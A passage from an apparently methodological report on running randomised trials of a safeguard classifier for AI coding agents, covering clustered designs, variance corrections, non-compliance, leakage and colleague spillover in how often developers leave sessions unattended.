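Random assignment can easily put the largest or strictest organisations in the same arm. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a remedy called SeedFinder, a tool that generates a couple of hundred random splits, compares the arms on pre-experiment data, and keeps the split with the fewest significant differences. In a safeguard trial, the obvious things to balance are size, the past share of unattended sessions and the strictness of managed settings.

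Hemming and Taljaard recommend adjusting the analysis for the factors the researchers balanced, and they warn against balancing too many. Balancing too many is riskiest in small trials. For example, there are 70 ways to split eight organisations into two equal arms. A randomisation test recalculates the result for every split that could have occurred, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If researchers accept only the 20 best-balanced splits, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, and no result can reach the usual 5% threshold.

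Microsoft found that pairing similar organisations and treating one of each pair consistently failed to improve balance or sensitivity. Organisations that were new to the product had no history to match on, and when one member of a pair did not appear in the test, the analysts had to drop the other. Pairing removed more than half of the data in the tests they examined.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives a formula that shows how good the matches must be to make up for such losses. An unpaired trial needs 1/(1 − r) times the sample of a paired one, where r is the correlation between the outcomes of paired organisations. If pairing loses half the data, r has to exceed 0.5 for pairing to help. Twenty firms that have signed up for a trial should drop out far less often than Microsoft's tenants, so pairing may still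 suit a small recruited study. The paper also cites evidence that researchers can ignore the pairs in the analysis and keep every cluster, at least in trials with a small number of relatively large clusters.

### Whether to tell administrators

If the vendor turns on the safeguard without telling administrators, they can't react to it, and the trial measures only how users respond to their own safeguard and to each other. The trial must inform administrators to capture the policy changes they would make in a real adoption.

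Researchers could measure that reaction with three arms, in which organisations get no safeguard, a silent safeguard or an announced one. The difference between the silent and announced arms would combine the administrators' reaction with any effect of the announcement on staff. Dated copies of each firm's managed settings would help separate the two. However, splitting the firms into three arms would reduce precision. With 60 firms of 100 users each and an ICC of 0.05, the standard error of a comparison between two arms is about 3.7 percentage points, so a policy reaction that adds 5 points to the unattended share would probably go undetected. Microsoft advises testing one variant at a time for this reason.

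Adding the safeguard without telling administrators may also be unacceptable, since they are responsible for their firm's security. If only one treated arm is possible, I would tell them, because a firm that adopts the safeguard outside a trial will know it has done so. The trial may still understate the reaction, because an administrator who expects the safeguard to disappear in three months has little reason to rewrite the firm's rules to account for it.

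Administrators at control firms also need a message. If they learn only that other firms have a new protection, they may install something similar or tighten their own rules. Promising them access after the trial gives them a reason to wait.

### How long to run it

LinkedIn's experiments typically last two to four weeks, according to Ba and colleagues. That may be long enough to test a redesigned notification page, but policies probably change more slowly. Suppose that administrators review their agent settings once a quarter, on dates spread evenly through the quarter, and that their reaction eventually adds 10 percentage points to the unattended share. Only 31% will have reviewed their settings by the end of a four-week trial, and the average increase measured over those four weeks would be about 1.5 points. A 26-week trial would measure the full 10 points if researchers used only the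 data from its second half.

The quarterly review is an assumption. Researchers could instead use the time between past changes to each firm's policy settings. Administrators may also want to see several months without incidents before they relax the settings, in which case the trial should run even longer.

The longer a trial runs, the more likely the vendor is to change the product during it. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default mode for different groups of customers twice in under seven weeks in 2026. If a vendor gives the control arm the safeguard halfway through, the comparison ends. Researchers therefore need either the vendor to keep the control arm's default fixed or administrators at the control firms to pin it in managed settings. Auto mode is now hard to test this way because firms that have it would need to give it up. A new safeguard is a better candidate because the vendor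 can choose at random which customers get it first.

### What to record

Researchers should log the mode and policy that each session actually used, since an assignment may never reach the user. They can also run the classifier silently in control sessions and log what it would have blocked. This is a form of counterfactual logging, which Microsoft uses to find control users who would have seen a new feature. In a safeguard trial, it would count preventable harmful actions, which helps to estimate H\*, the harm expected if behaviour stayed the same. As with old logs, though, it can't show what a blocked agent would have tried next. Firms would also have to agree in advance to let researchers record dangerous actions without stopping them.

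Researchers need to track the number of users as carefully as their behaviour, because new users can change a firm's average. Suppose a treated firm has 100 users, who raise the share of sessions they leave unattended from 35% to 45%. The safeguard also persuades 20 cautious colleagues to try the agent, and they leave only 10% of their sessions unattended. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the firm's share rises to about 39%, an increase of only 4 points, although the original users' share rose by 10.

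Ba and colleagues check for this problem by comparing the number of contracts in each arm with the planned number, and by comparing active seats per contract between arms after adjusting for the number before the experiment. About 7% of LinkedIn's enterprise tests had a mismatch. The contract check found none of them, because nearly every contract has at least one active seat. When researchers can't find the cause of a mismatch in seats, Ba and colleagues recommend analysing the numerator and denominator separately. Here that means reporting unattended and total sessions per organisation alongside the share.

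### The cost of unequal sizes

The basic design effect assumes that every organisation has the same number of users. Real customers differ enormously. A small business may have 2 to 10 LinkedIn seats and a multinational 10,000 or more. Rutterford and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case:

**Design effect = 1 + ((1 + CV²)m − 1) × ICC**

Here m is the average size and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of size divided by its mean. They recommend allowing for unequal sizes when the CV exceeds 0.23. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* puts the CV of general practice size at 0.53 and 0.56 in two British trials. With an average size of 100 users and an ICC of 0.05, a CV of 0.56 raises the design effect only from 5.95 to about 7.5.

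The number of users per software customer could easily have a CV of 2. For example, if 950 organisations have 54 users each and 50 have 972, the average is about 100 and the CV is 2. The design effect is then 25.95, so the trial's 100,000 users give as much information as about 3,850 independent ones. If the organisations were all the same size, the same number of users would give as much information as about 16,800 independent ones.

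Microsoft found in research on its own products that the smallest effect detectable in tenant-randomised tests was at least ten times as large as in user-randomised tests. The detectable effect grows with the square root of the variance, so this corresponds to a design effect of at least 100. Ba and colleagues similarly write that the variance of LinkedIn's enterprise experiments can be two or more orders of magnitude larger. A design effect of about 100 would result from an average of 100 users per organisation, a CV of 2 in organisation size and an ICC of 0.2.

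### Averaging over users or over organisations

The formula above applies to an average that gives every user equal weight. Researchers can instead calculate one figure for each organisation and weight those figures equally. The two averages differ when the effect depends on the organisation's size.

*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 people, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 across people and 3 across clusters. Both are correct, but the first describes the treatment's effect on the whole population and the second describes its effect on a typical hospital, school or firm.

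Suppose that in the imagined trial of 1,000 organisations, adopting the safeguard raises the unattended share by 30 percentage points in small firms and by 10 in large ones, perhaps because large firms have stricter rules. The large firms make up 5% of organisations but nearly half of users.

| Analysis | Estimated effect | Standard error | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each user | 20 points | 1.5 points | The change across everyone's work |
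| Equal weight for each organisation | 29 points | 0.8 points | The change in an average organisation |
| Mixed-effects model | 29 points | 0.8 points | Neither, exactly |

The standard errors ignore the noise from differences in the effect itself. A vendor that wants to know how much more work will run unattended across all its customers should use the 20-point figure. The 29-point figure is closer to what most administrators would see, but an administrator of a large firm should use the 10-point figure for firms of that size.

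A mixed-effects model, a common way to analyse clustered data, uses weights that reduce noise. Kahan and colleagues warn that it can therefore give biased answers to both questions when effects vary with organisation size. In this example, its estimate is close to the average over organisations, but the weights depend on the ICC, so a different ICC could move the estimate away from that average.

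Sampling changes the weights too. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) notes that a simple difference in means generally weights each cluster by the number of people sampled from it. If researchers sample 54 users from every organisation, they estimate the average over organisations without reweighting. This sample of 54,000 users carries as much information about that average as 14,800 independent users. It estimates a different quantity from the analysis that weights all 100,000 users equally, but is much more precise because no large firm can dominate it.

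### Calculating the uncertainty

For an average over users or sessions, the delta method gives a standard error that allows for clustering. Let Nᵢ be the number of sessions in organisation i and Sᵢ the number that ran unattended. In an arm with K organisations, the unattended share R is the sum of all the Sᵢ divided by the sum of all the Nᵢ. Both sums vary by chance, because a different draw of organisations would have changed the total number of sessions as well as the unattended ones. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, approximate the ratio with a straight line around its average, which gives:

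**Var(R) ≈ [Var(S) − 2R × Cov(S, N) + R² × Var(N)] / (K × N̄²)**

N̄ is the average number of sessions per organisation. The part in square brackets is the variance of Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ, which is how many more unattended sessions an organisation had than expected at the arm's overall rate. If that rate is 35%, an organisation with 45 unattended sessions out of 100 has 10 more than expected, and one with 450 out of 1,000 has 100 more. Both run 45% of their sessions unattended, but the larger one adds 100 times as much to the variance because the formula squares the difference. The variance of the difference between the arms is the sum of their two variances.

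Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 clusters of very different sizes. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0090. Treating every observation as independent gave a figure of 0.0052, while the delta method gave 0.0091. A mixed-effects model produced a good estimate of uncertainty, but its average estimate was 0.547 instead of the true 0.667 because it gave small clusters too much weight.

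Analysts can then reduce the noise by using each organisation's earlier behaviour. Microsoft and LinkedIn both do this with a method called CUPED:

**Adjusted effect = (R₁ − R₀) − θ × (P₁ − P₀)**

R₁ and R₀ are the unattended shares of the treated and control arms during the trial, and P₁ and P₀ are their shares beforehand. The coefficient θ is the covariance between the earlier and later shares divided by the variance of the earlier ones. If the treated arm is 21 points above the control arm during the trial, was 5 points above it beforehand, and θ is 0.8, the adjusted effect is 21 − 0.8 × 5 = 17 points.

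With the best θ, a fraction 1 − r² of the variance remains, where r is the correlation between earlier and later behaviour. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36%, which would cut the standard error in the earlier trial of 20 firms with 100 users each from 5.2 points to 3.1. Ba and colleagues report that adding more predictors and a flexible machine-learning model removed up to 30% of the variance that CUPED left.

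Microsoft suggests using one to two weeks of earlier data. For agent safeguards, the default mode should stay the same throughout those weeks, because a firm's behaviour before a change may predict little about its behaviour afterwards.

Microsoft got its best results by combining CUPED with capping, which limits the influence of extreme values, here those beyond the 99th percentile. This improved sensitivity by more than 80% for most count measures and by up to 97% for some user-level ones. If these figures refer to variance, an 80% cut would shrink the smallest detectable effect by 55%, from ten times that of a user-level test to about four and a half times. Organisation-level tests at Microsoft were still less sensitive than user-level ones, and the company recommends them only when necessary.

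Capping extreme values suits the number of sessions per user, where one automated job can produce thousands. It is a poor choice for measuring harm, because the extreme values include events the safeguard exists to prevent, such as an agent wiping a production database. Researchers could count harmful incidents instead of deleted files, which limits the influence of one disaster without discarding it.

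### When there are few organisations

The usual formulas for standard errors assume many clusters. With few clusters, they tend to give standard errors that are too small, which leads to too many false positives. Hemming and Taljaard recommend corrections below about 40 clusters, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* notes that the median cluster trial may have as few as 12. A common correction replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution based on the number of clusters, which widens the confidence interval.

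The nominal number of clusters can flatter a trial. Twenty organisations with a CV of 2, 100 users on average and an ICC of 0.05 carry less information about the average user than five equal-sized ones would. *Cluster-Robust Inference (2022)*, a guide to these methods, therefore suggests leaving out each cluster in turn and reporting how the estimate changes. If the effect falls from 30 points to 12 when one bank leaves the sample, readers should know. The same estimates also give a jackknife standard error:

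**Standard error = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(b₍g₎ − b)²]**

G is the number of organisations, b the full estimate and b₍g₎ the estimate without organisation g.

The guide also recommends the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. Researchers fit a model that assumes the safeguard has no effect, then create thousands of artificial data sets by randomly choosing organisations and reversing the signs of all their model errors. They count how often chance alone produces a result as extreme as the real one. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections (2026)* warns that the method becomes unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment. A pilot that gives the safeguard to 3 firms and keeps 37 as controls therefore provides much weaker evidence than a sample of 40 firms would normally provide.

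Researchers can test the whole analysis before the trial by repeatedly assigning an imaginary safeguard to organisations in old logs. About 5% of these assignments should show a significant effect at the 5% level. If 20% do, the standard errors are too small.

### When administrators refuse or override the assignment

Some administrators in the treatment arm will turn the safeguard off, and some in the control arm will find a way to turn it on. The main analysis should still keep every organisation in its assigned arm. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering the safeguard.

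Grouping organisations by what they did, rather than by their assignment, would lose the benefit of randomisation. Suppose that 20% of administrators refuse auto mode regardless of assignment, and that their firms run 15% of sessions unattended. In the other firms, the safeguard raises the share of unattended sessions from 35% to 65%.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By original assignment | 55% − 31% | 24 points |
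| Treated firms that adopted against all controls | 65% − 31% | 34 points |
| All firms with the safeguard against all without | 65% − 28.3% | 36.7 points |
| Instrumental-variable estimate | 24 / 0.8 | 30 points |

The two comparisons based on actual adoption are too high because the firms that refused were stricter to begin with. An instrumental-variable estimate avoids this by dividing the effect of assignment by the amount assignment raised adoption. Assignment had an effect of 24 points and raised adoption from zero to 80%, so the estimate is 24/0.8 = 30 points, which is correct for firms that adopt when assigned. It does not measure the effect adoption would have in the firms that refused. Its standard error is also 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the assignment effect.

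The method assumes that assignment affects behaviour only through adoption. This assumption fails if an administrator receives the researchers' letter, refuses the safeguard and bans bypass mode instead. The method also assumes that no administrator does the opposite of what the assignment encourages. "Adoption" should mean the administrator's decision to enable the safeguard, so that developers who then switch back to Manual count as part of the effect rather than as an error in measuring it.

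Refusals can also look like offsetting. Suppose a safeguard would halve harm from 1.4 to 0.7 incidents per 1,000 sessions and nobody changes their behaviour in response, but a fifth of the firms assigned to it refuse it. Harm in the treated arm is then 0.84. Researchers who expected 0.7 would calculate an offset share of 20%, although the true share is zero. The expected harm has to allow for the firms that never had the safeguard.

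### Leakage between organisations

Rules and habits can spread from one firm to another through contractors, public repositories and copied files, even when researchers randomise whole organisations. Madatha found many files duplicated across organisations.

The effect on the estimate depends on whether the safeguard itself leaks to the control arm or only the risk-taking does. In the invented firm described earlier, full adoption raises the unattended share from 20% to 50% and cuts harm from 1.4 to 1.0. Suppose a trial assigns many such firms, and leakage raises the control arm's unattended share to 23%. Control users may have copied some of the risk-taking, or a tenth of the control firms may have obtained the safeguard and responded to it in full.

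| What leaks | Difference in unattended share | Measured reduction in harm | Measured offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 points | 0.40 | 43% |
| Risk-taking | 27 points | 0.46 | 37% |
| The safeguard, to 10% of control firms | 27 points | 0.36 | 47% |

Both kinds of leakage shrink the difference in behaviour by the same amount, so researchers can't tell from the unattended share which one occurred. They also need to know which control firms have obtained the safeguard.

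Leakage can also come from the vendor, for example if both arms share a classifier that learns from the treated firms' data. Microsoft advises checking for such shared components before an experiment begins. Not updating the agent's model or the classifier for six months would prevent this leakage, if the vendor agrees to it.

To detect leakage through people and files, researchers can compare control firms that have many links to treated firms against control firms that have few. Well-connected firms probably differ in other ways, so a gap between the two groups is only weak evidence of leakage. A stronger design would randomly vary the share of treated firms across industries or regions, just as a trial inside a firm can vary the share of treated users.

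## Separating a user's own response from colleagues' influence

A trial that assigns whole firms can show that full adoption of a safeguard raises the share of unattended sessions by 30 percentage points. It can't divide those 30 points between users' responses to their own safeguard and the influence of their colleagues, because every treated user works among treated colleagues and every control user works among untreated ones. Vazquez-Bare (2019) points out in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* that researchers can then recover only the total effect. The two arms would have the same averages whether users' responses to their own safeguard accounted for all 30 points, or for 10 points with colleagues' influence adding the other 20.

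A firm that wants to limit offsetting needs to know how much of it comes from developers' own response to the safeguard and how much from their colleagues' influence. If developers relax because they have a classifier themselves, the firm could change the safeguard, for example by asking them to review a random sample of actions. If they relax because their colleagues have, or because the administrator has loosened the rules, locking the permission rules before the rollout might achieve more. Separating the two effects also helps predict what would happen if only some staff got the safeguard.

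### Assigning a saturation, then users

To separate the two influences, researchers need some users who have the safeguard while most of their colleagues don't, and some who lack it while most of their colleagues have it. A two-stage design, or randomised saturation design, creates both groups. Researchers first randomly assign each organisation a saturation, the share of its users who will get the safeguard. They then randomly choose which of its users get it. They can balance the first stage as they would a trial of whole organisations.

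Suppose that 40 firms like the invented one take part, with 100 users each, and that researchers assign ten firms to each of four saturations. With enough firms to average out chance differences, the unattended shares would be:

| Saturation | Users without the safeguard | Users with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | (none) |
| 25% | 25% | 35% |
| 75% | 35% | 45% |
| 100% | (none) | 50% |

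*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) describes two familiar designs as special cases of this one. If every firm has a saturation of 50%, the trial randomises users within firms. If half the firms have a saturation of 0% and the other half 100%, it randomises whole firms.

The second stage works only if researchers can switch the safeguard on for individual users. A managed setting that covers a whole workspace would override those individual settings. As in a trial of whole organisations, administrators should know about the safeguard, including roughly how many of their staff have it.

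### Calculating the three effects

Jiang, Imai and Malani (2022), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, give unbiased estimators for direct and spillover effects in this design. Let Ȳ(z, s) be the average outcome of users with assignment z in organisations with saturation s, where z is 1 for users with the safeguard and 0 for the rest. Researchers average the users within each organisation first and then average the organisations, so every organisation has equal weight. The estimators are simple differences between these averages:

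**Direct effect at saturation s = Ȳ(1, s) − Ȳ(0, s)**

**Spillover effect from s to s′ = Ȳ(z, s′) − Ȳ(z, s)**

The total effect follows from the same averages:

**Total effect = Ȳ(1, 100%) − Ȳ(0, 0%)**

In the example, the direct effect is 35 − 25 = 10 points at a saturation of 25%, and 45 − 35 = 10 points at 75%. Raising saturation from 25% to 75% increases the outcome by 10 points through spillover, from 25% to 35% for users without the safeguard and from 35% to 45% for users with it. The total effect is 50 − 20 = 30 points.

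The 10-point spillover covers only the increase in saturation from 25% to 75%, which is half of the range from no adoption to full adoption. Over the full range, the unattended share in the table rises by 30 points, from 20% to 50%. It rises by 5 points when a quarter of colleagues get the safeguard, 10 when the user gets it too, 10 when the next half of colleagues get it, and 5 when the last quarter do. The user's own response therefore accounts for a third of the total effect, and colleagues' influence accounts for two thirds.

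The total splits this cleanly only because the two influences add up without interacting. The direct effect on harm in the same firm grows with saturation, so the split would depend on the saturation at which the user gets the safeguard. Jiang and colleagues also define a marginal direct effect, which averages the direct effects over all the saturations in a trial. This summary is convenient, but they warn that it depends on how many organisations the researchers assigned to each saturation. Two trials of the same safeguard could therefore produce different marginal direct effects that are both correct.

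### What the estimators assume

The design allows users to influence each other within an organisation but assumes no influence between organisations. If habits spread from the firms at 100% to the firms at 0%, the measured total effect shrinks, as it does in a trial of whole organisations. The direct effect is more robust because it compares users in the same firm, so any spread that raises everyone's unattended share by the same amount cancels out.

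Jiang and colleagues also assume that a user's outcome depends on how many colleagues have the safeguard, not which ones. Their estimates are unbiased without this assumption, but valid standard errors require it or a similar assumption. Vazquez-Bare discusses when it is reasonable. In a classroom vaccination programme, the number of vaccinated children may be all that matters, because the whole class shares a room. But when news of microfinance loans spread through Indian villages, adoption depended on the social connections of the first people to hear about them.

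A software firm probably resembles the villages more than the classroom. Colleagues may copy a lead engineer's configuration far more than a new hire's. In that case, a two-stage trial estimates the average spillover across all the groups of colleagues who could have received the safeguard. That average is a good guide for a firm that also chooses its first users at random, but few firms do. A firm that starts with its most senior developers could see much more spillover at 25% saturation than the trial estimated.

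### When the administrator reacts at a threshold

In the example, researchers can draw a straight line through results for only a few saturations and extend it to full adoption, because every additional colleague has the same influence. Administrators, however, are less likely to respond gradually, because a permission rule is either in force or not.

Suppose colleagues don't copy each other, but the administrator loosens the rules for everyone once half the staff have the safeguard. This adds 20 points to every user's unattended share. Now suppose the administrator instead waits to make the same change until everybody has the safeguard. The total effect is 30 points in both cases, as it was with gradual influence.

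| | Gradual influence | Reaction at half | Reaction at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Saturation 25%, without / with | 25% / 35% | 20% / 30% | 20% / 30% |
| Saturation 75%, without / with | 35% / 45% | 40% / 50% | 20% / 30% |
| Saturation 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total effect, from a line through 25% and 75% | 30 points | 50 points | 10 points |
| True total effect | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |

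A trial that used only the two middle saturations would overstate the total effect by 20 points in one firm and miss two thirds of it in the other. Fitting the line to all four saturations reduces the error, giving totals of 34 and 26 points. But a trial that includes firms at 0% and 100% doesn't need the line, since it can compare those firms directly. The middle saturations then show roughly where colleagues' influence begins. In the firm that reacts at half, the researchers would know only that the change happened between 25% and 75%.

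Vazquez-Bare finds a comparable pattern in data from a Bogotá cash-transfer programme that aimed to keep children in school. The programme selected children individually, so some had treated siblings and others did not. In 168 households with three registered children, having one treated sibling raised an untreated child's attendance by 14.6 percentage points and having two raised it by 14.0, so the second sibling seems to have added nothing. Among treated children, having treated siblings lowered attendance by 4 or 5 points.

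A regression with a single straight line for the share of treated siblings estimated the spillover at 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Allowing untreated children their own line gave 16.9 points, higher than either of the separate estimates. Vazquez-Bare shows that a straight line can misestimate the spillover because its slope gives negative weight to the effect of having few treated siblings and positive weight to the effect of having many. An effect that appears with the first treated sibling and then stays level therefore partly cancels out. He recommends estimating each combination separately or, if there are too many, grouping them, for example into "no treated siblings" and "at least one".

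### How many firms it takes

Spillover is harder to measure than the direct effect because estimating it means comparing users in different firms, and some firms are stricter overall than others. Estimates of the direct effect compare users in the same firm, so these firm-wide differences don't affect them.

With the earlier assumptions of an ICC of 0.05 and one randomly chosen session per user, the trial of 40 firms would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for the direct effect and about 5.9 points for the spillover between 25% and 75% saturation among users without the safeguard. Both true effects are 10 points, so the trial would almost certainly detect the direct effect but would have only a 40% chance of detecting the spillover at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 27 firms at each of the two middle saturations instead of ten.

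The firms at 0% offer a better comparison. In firms where 75% of users have the safeguard, users without it run 35% of their sessions unattended, compared with 20% in the firms at 0%. This 15-point spillover has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so a study with the same 40 firms has roughly a 74% chance of detecting it. According to Vazquez-Bare, many economics experiments use this kind of comparison, between untreated people in partly treated groups and people in entirely untreated groups.

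The choice of middle saturations also affects power. For ten firms at each saturation, the figures are:

| Middle saturations | True spillover between them | Standard error of spillover | Standard error of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 4 points | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 25% and 75% | 10 points | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% and 90% | 16 points | 6.8 points | 3.5 points |

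Moving the saturations further apart increases the spillover much faster than it increases the standard error. At 90%, only ten users per firm lack the safeguard, so their average is noisier. But the standard error rises only from 5.9 to 6.8 points, because the differences between firms, about half of the variance at this spacing, stay the same. However, wide spacing makes the estimate of the direct effect less precise and gives less information about where a threshold lies. It also doesn't suit small firms, since 10% of a firm with ten users is one person.

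Assigning firms to middle saturations also makes the estimate of the total effect less precise. Its standard error would be about 3.7 points if all 40 firms were at 0% or 100%, but it is 5.2 with half of them in the middle. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, prove more generally that a design's power to detect average effects declines as its ability to identify spillover grows. Researchers who mainly want the total effect could therefore put more firms at 0% and 100% and accept a rougher estimate of how much comes from a user's own response and how much from colleagues' influence.

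A trial can test for spillover by giving the safeguard to 25% of users in half its firms and 75% in the other half. If there is no spillover, a formula from Jiang and colleagues implies that this trial would estimate the safeguard's effect with about 27% more variance than one that randomised users individually, but only about a fifth of the variance of one that randomised whole firms. Cai and colleagues show that without spillover, the most precise simple comparison comes from either treating the same share of users in every group or randomising whole groups. With spillover, another design may be more precise.

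These trials can be large. Jiang and colleagues applied their methods to a trial in 436 Indian villages, where researchers offered free enrolment in a health insurance programme to 90%, 70% or 50% of eligible households. For hospital stays measured at the end of the study, the direct effect was 6.6 percentage points higher in villages at 90% than in those at 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 13.5. None of the spillover estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. Because no village had a saturation of 0% or 100%, researchers could not estimate the total effect without extrapolating.

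Jiang and colleagues then calculated how many villages a new trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting effects of 5 points. For one measure of hospital stays, it would need 400 villages to detect direct effects and 857 to detect spillover. For an earlier measure, with an ICC of 0.42 instead of 0.11, the figures were 803 and 2,230. They attribute the gap between the direct and spillover figures to the small part of the sample at a saturation of 70%. Splitting the sample more evenly across saturations would help, but it wouldn't remove the differences between villages, which affect spillover estimates most.

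### Letting chance vary the treated share

Researchers may not need to assign saturations. If they toss a coin for each user, some groups will by chance have many treated members and others few. Vazquez-Bare proves that this variation is enough to identify every direct and spillover effect, as long as each combination of a person's own assignment and number of treated colleagues has some chance of occurring. The Bogotá programme had no second stage, but researchers could still use its data to measure the spillover between siblings.

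The method works in small groups because it is common for everyone or no one in them to get the safeguard. If a coin toss decides for each person, this happens in a quarter of teams of three. In a firm of 100, between 40% and 60% of people would get the safeguard about 96% of the time, and the chance that nobody gets it is about one in a million trillion trillion. The trial would therefore contain no firm that resembles one before adoption, when nobody has the safeguard, or after it, when everybody does.

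Vazquez-Bare simulated this problem with 300 groups, trying to estimate how an untreated person's outcome changes when everyone else in the group is treated instead of no one. When coin tosses decided who was treated, groups of three always provided enough data. With groups of nine, 57% of trials had too few people in one of the two situations to calculate the estimate, and with groups of twelve this rose to 98.5%. When he instead randomly chose how many members of each group to treat, with every number from zero to the whole group equally likely, he could calculate the estimate in every trial.

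Assuming a straight line allows an estimate in large firms, but one too imprecise to use. In 40 firms of 100 users, assigning users by coin toss would make the treated share vary between firms with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. The standard error for colleagues' full influence would be about 37 points, when the true value is 20. A trial that treated 25% of users in half its firms and 75% in the other half would need only a twenty-fifth as many firms for the same precision. It would also need less extrapolation, although the threshold example shows that even this smaller extrapolation can mislead.

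Assigning the safeguard to individual users by coin toss can still be informative about teams inside a large firm. In a team of five, each member has a one in sixteen chance that none of their four teammates has the safeguard. With several hundred teams, researchers could compare users who have different numbers of treated teammates and estimate how far imitation spreads within a team. They could not use this comparison to estimate the effect of a rule that the administrator changes for the whole firm, because such a rule affects every team equally.

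### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports the largest randomised experiment on AI tools to have examined colleagues' access. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, and the researchers followed them for up to six months. Workers with access spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Their time in meetings, which is harder to change without colleagues' agreement, stayed about the same.

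To see whether colleagues made a difference, the researchers used records of meetings, calls, emails, chats and shared documents to identify each worker's closest coworkers, seven on average. They then split the sample at the median share of coworkers with Copilot, 11.9%, and estimated the effect of a worker's own access in each half. Access saved workers 1.43 hours a week on email in the half with more licensed coworkers and 1.16 hours in the other half. The difference between the halves was not statistically significant for this or any other outcome.

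This is some evidence that the benefit of having Copilot doesn't depend heavily on whether one or two close colleagues have it too, but it is weak because the estimates are imprecise. If we treat the two halves as independent, the difference in email savings has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9 hours, and the upper end is more than two thirds of the average saving. For documents that several people edited, Copilot cut the time to completion by 54 hours in one half and 18 in the other, a difference of 36 hours with an interval from roughly −23 to 96.

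The contrast in saturation was also small. Even in the half with more licensed coworkers, an average of only 37% of coworkers had access, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, a small fraction of its Office users, so administrators had little reason to change rules for everyone. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about firms where most people have the tool.

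A more basic limit is that the comparison tests only whether colleagues' access changes the effect of a worker's *own* access. Colleagues could have a large influence without changing that effect. In the invented firm, a user's own safeguard adds 10 points at both 25% and 75% saturation, so the same test would find no difference, even though the higher saturation raises everyone's unattended share by 10 points. To detect that spillover, researchers would have to compare the control workers in one half with those in the other. But the trial did not randomise the share of coworkers with access. Firms had to randomise only some of their licences, and workers in departments that received many of the remaining licences probably differed in other ways.

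The researchers also measured how people spent their time, and they studied a writing assistant, which gives its users little to supervise. Their null result for email and meetings is therefore weak evidence about whether developers copy each other's permission settings.

Data on Copilot use suggest that the firm may matter more than the team. Among workers with access, the firm explained 25.6% of the variation in how often they used it. A model based on workers' earlier habits explained 11.8% of the variation, and adding the share of coworkers with access raised this only to 11.9%. The researchers can't say what caused the differences between firms, but they suggest training and management practices as possible causes. If supervision habits follow the same pattern, a trial that varied saturation only within teams would miss most of the influence.

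## Looking for spillover in data that already exist

Most firms will never join a trial that varies how many of their developers have a safeguard. But they have logs, and vendors have results from experiments they ran for other reasons. These data can sometimes show whether one developer influenced another, if someone recorded which settings each developer was using and where those settings came from.

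### What the logs have to record

| What to record | What researchers can't see without it |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Who Ben's colleagues are, so any influence on him looks like his own choice |
| Repository, and the folder where the session started | Rules that reached Ben through a shared settings file |
| Source of each setting | Whether the administrator, the team or Ben himself loosened his rules |
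| Date of each policy change | An administrator's reaction, which looks like a gradual change in habits |
| Share of colleagues who have the safeguard, by date | Imitation, because there is nothing to compare Ben's changes with |

According to Coralogix, a monitoring company, every Claude Code event carries identifiers for the session, user and organisation, so researchers can at least group colleagues. Anthropic documents that recent versions of Cowork, another of its agents, also export the permission mode and the classifier's verdict, which together let researchers tell a session in auto mode from one with no checks at all.

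The source of a setting is harder to recover. Anthropic lists six values for how the agent got permission to act, including "user_permanent", "user_temporary" and "config". Suppose Ben's agent runs a Python command and the log records the source as "config". The administrator may have allowed the command for everyone, which is a policy reaction. Ana may have committed a rule to the repository, which is spillover through a shared file. Or Ben may have written the rule himself, which may be neither. Claude Code's newer log of managed settings can identify rules set by the administrator, but researchers also need the repository's history to distinguish Ana's rule from Ben's.

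Claude Code's telemetry is also opt-in and hides prompts and tool arguments by default, as Niemi explains on the website of the software company Elastic. Without the arguments, a log records that a shell command ran, but not whether it listed a folder or deleted one.

Researchers have to calculate the share of colleagues who have the safeguard, and gaps in the logs can make that figure badly wrong. If a firm has 100 developers but logs only 60, and 30 of those 60 have the safeguard, the share appears to be 50%. If none of the other 40 have it, the true share is 30%.

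### Two experiments side by side

A vendor can check for spillover by testing a feature on individual users and on whole organisations at the same time, then comparing the results. Some companies do this routinely. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a framework that runs both kinds of trial by default. It does so partly because the noise added by clustering can outweigh the bias it removes, and the comparison shows afterwards whether clustering was justified.

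Researchers at LinkedIn and several universities turned the comparison into a formal test, which Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, set out as follows:

1. Divide users into clusters of equal size.
2. Randomly put each cluster into one of two parts of the experiment.
3. In the first part, assign users to the treatment individually. In the second, assign whole clusters.
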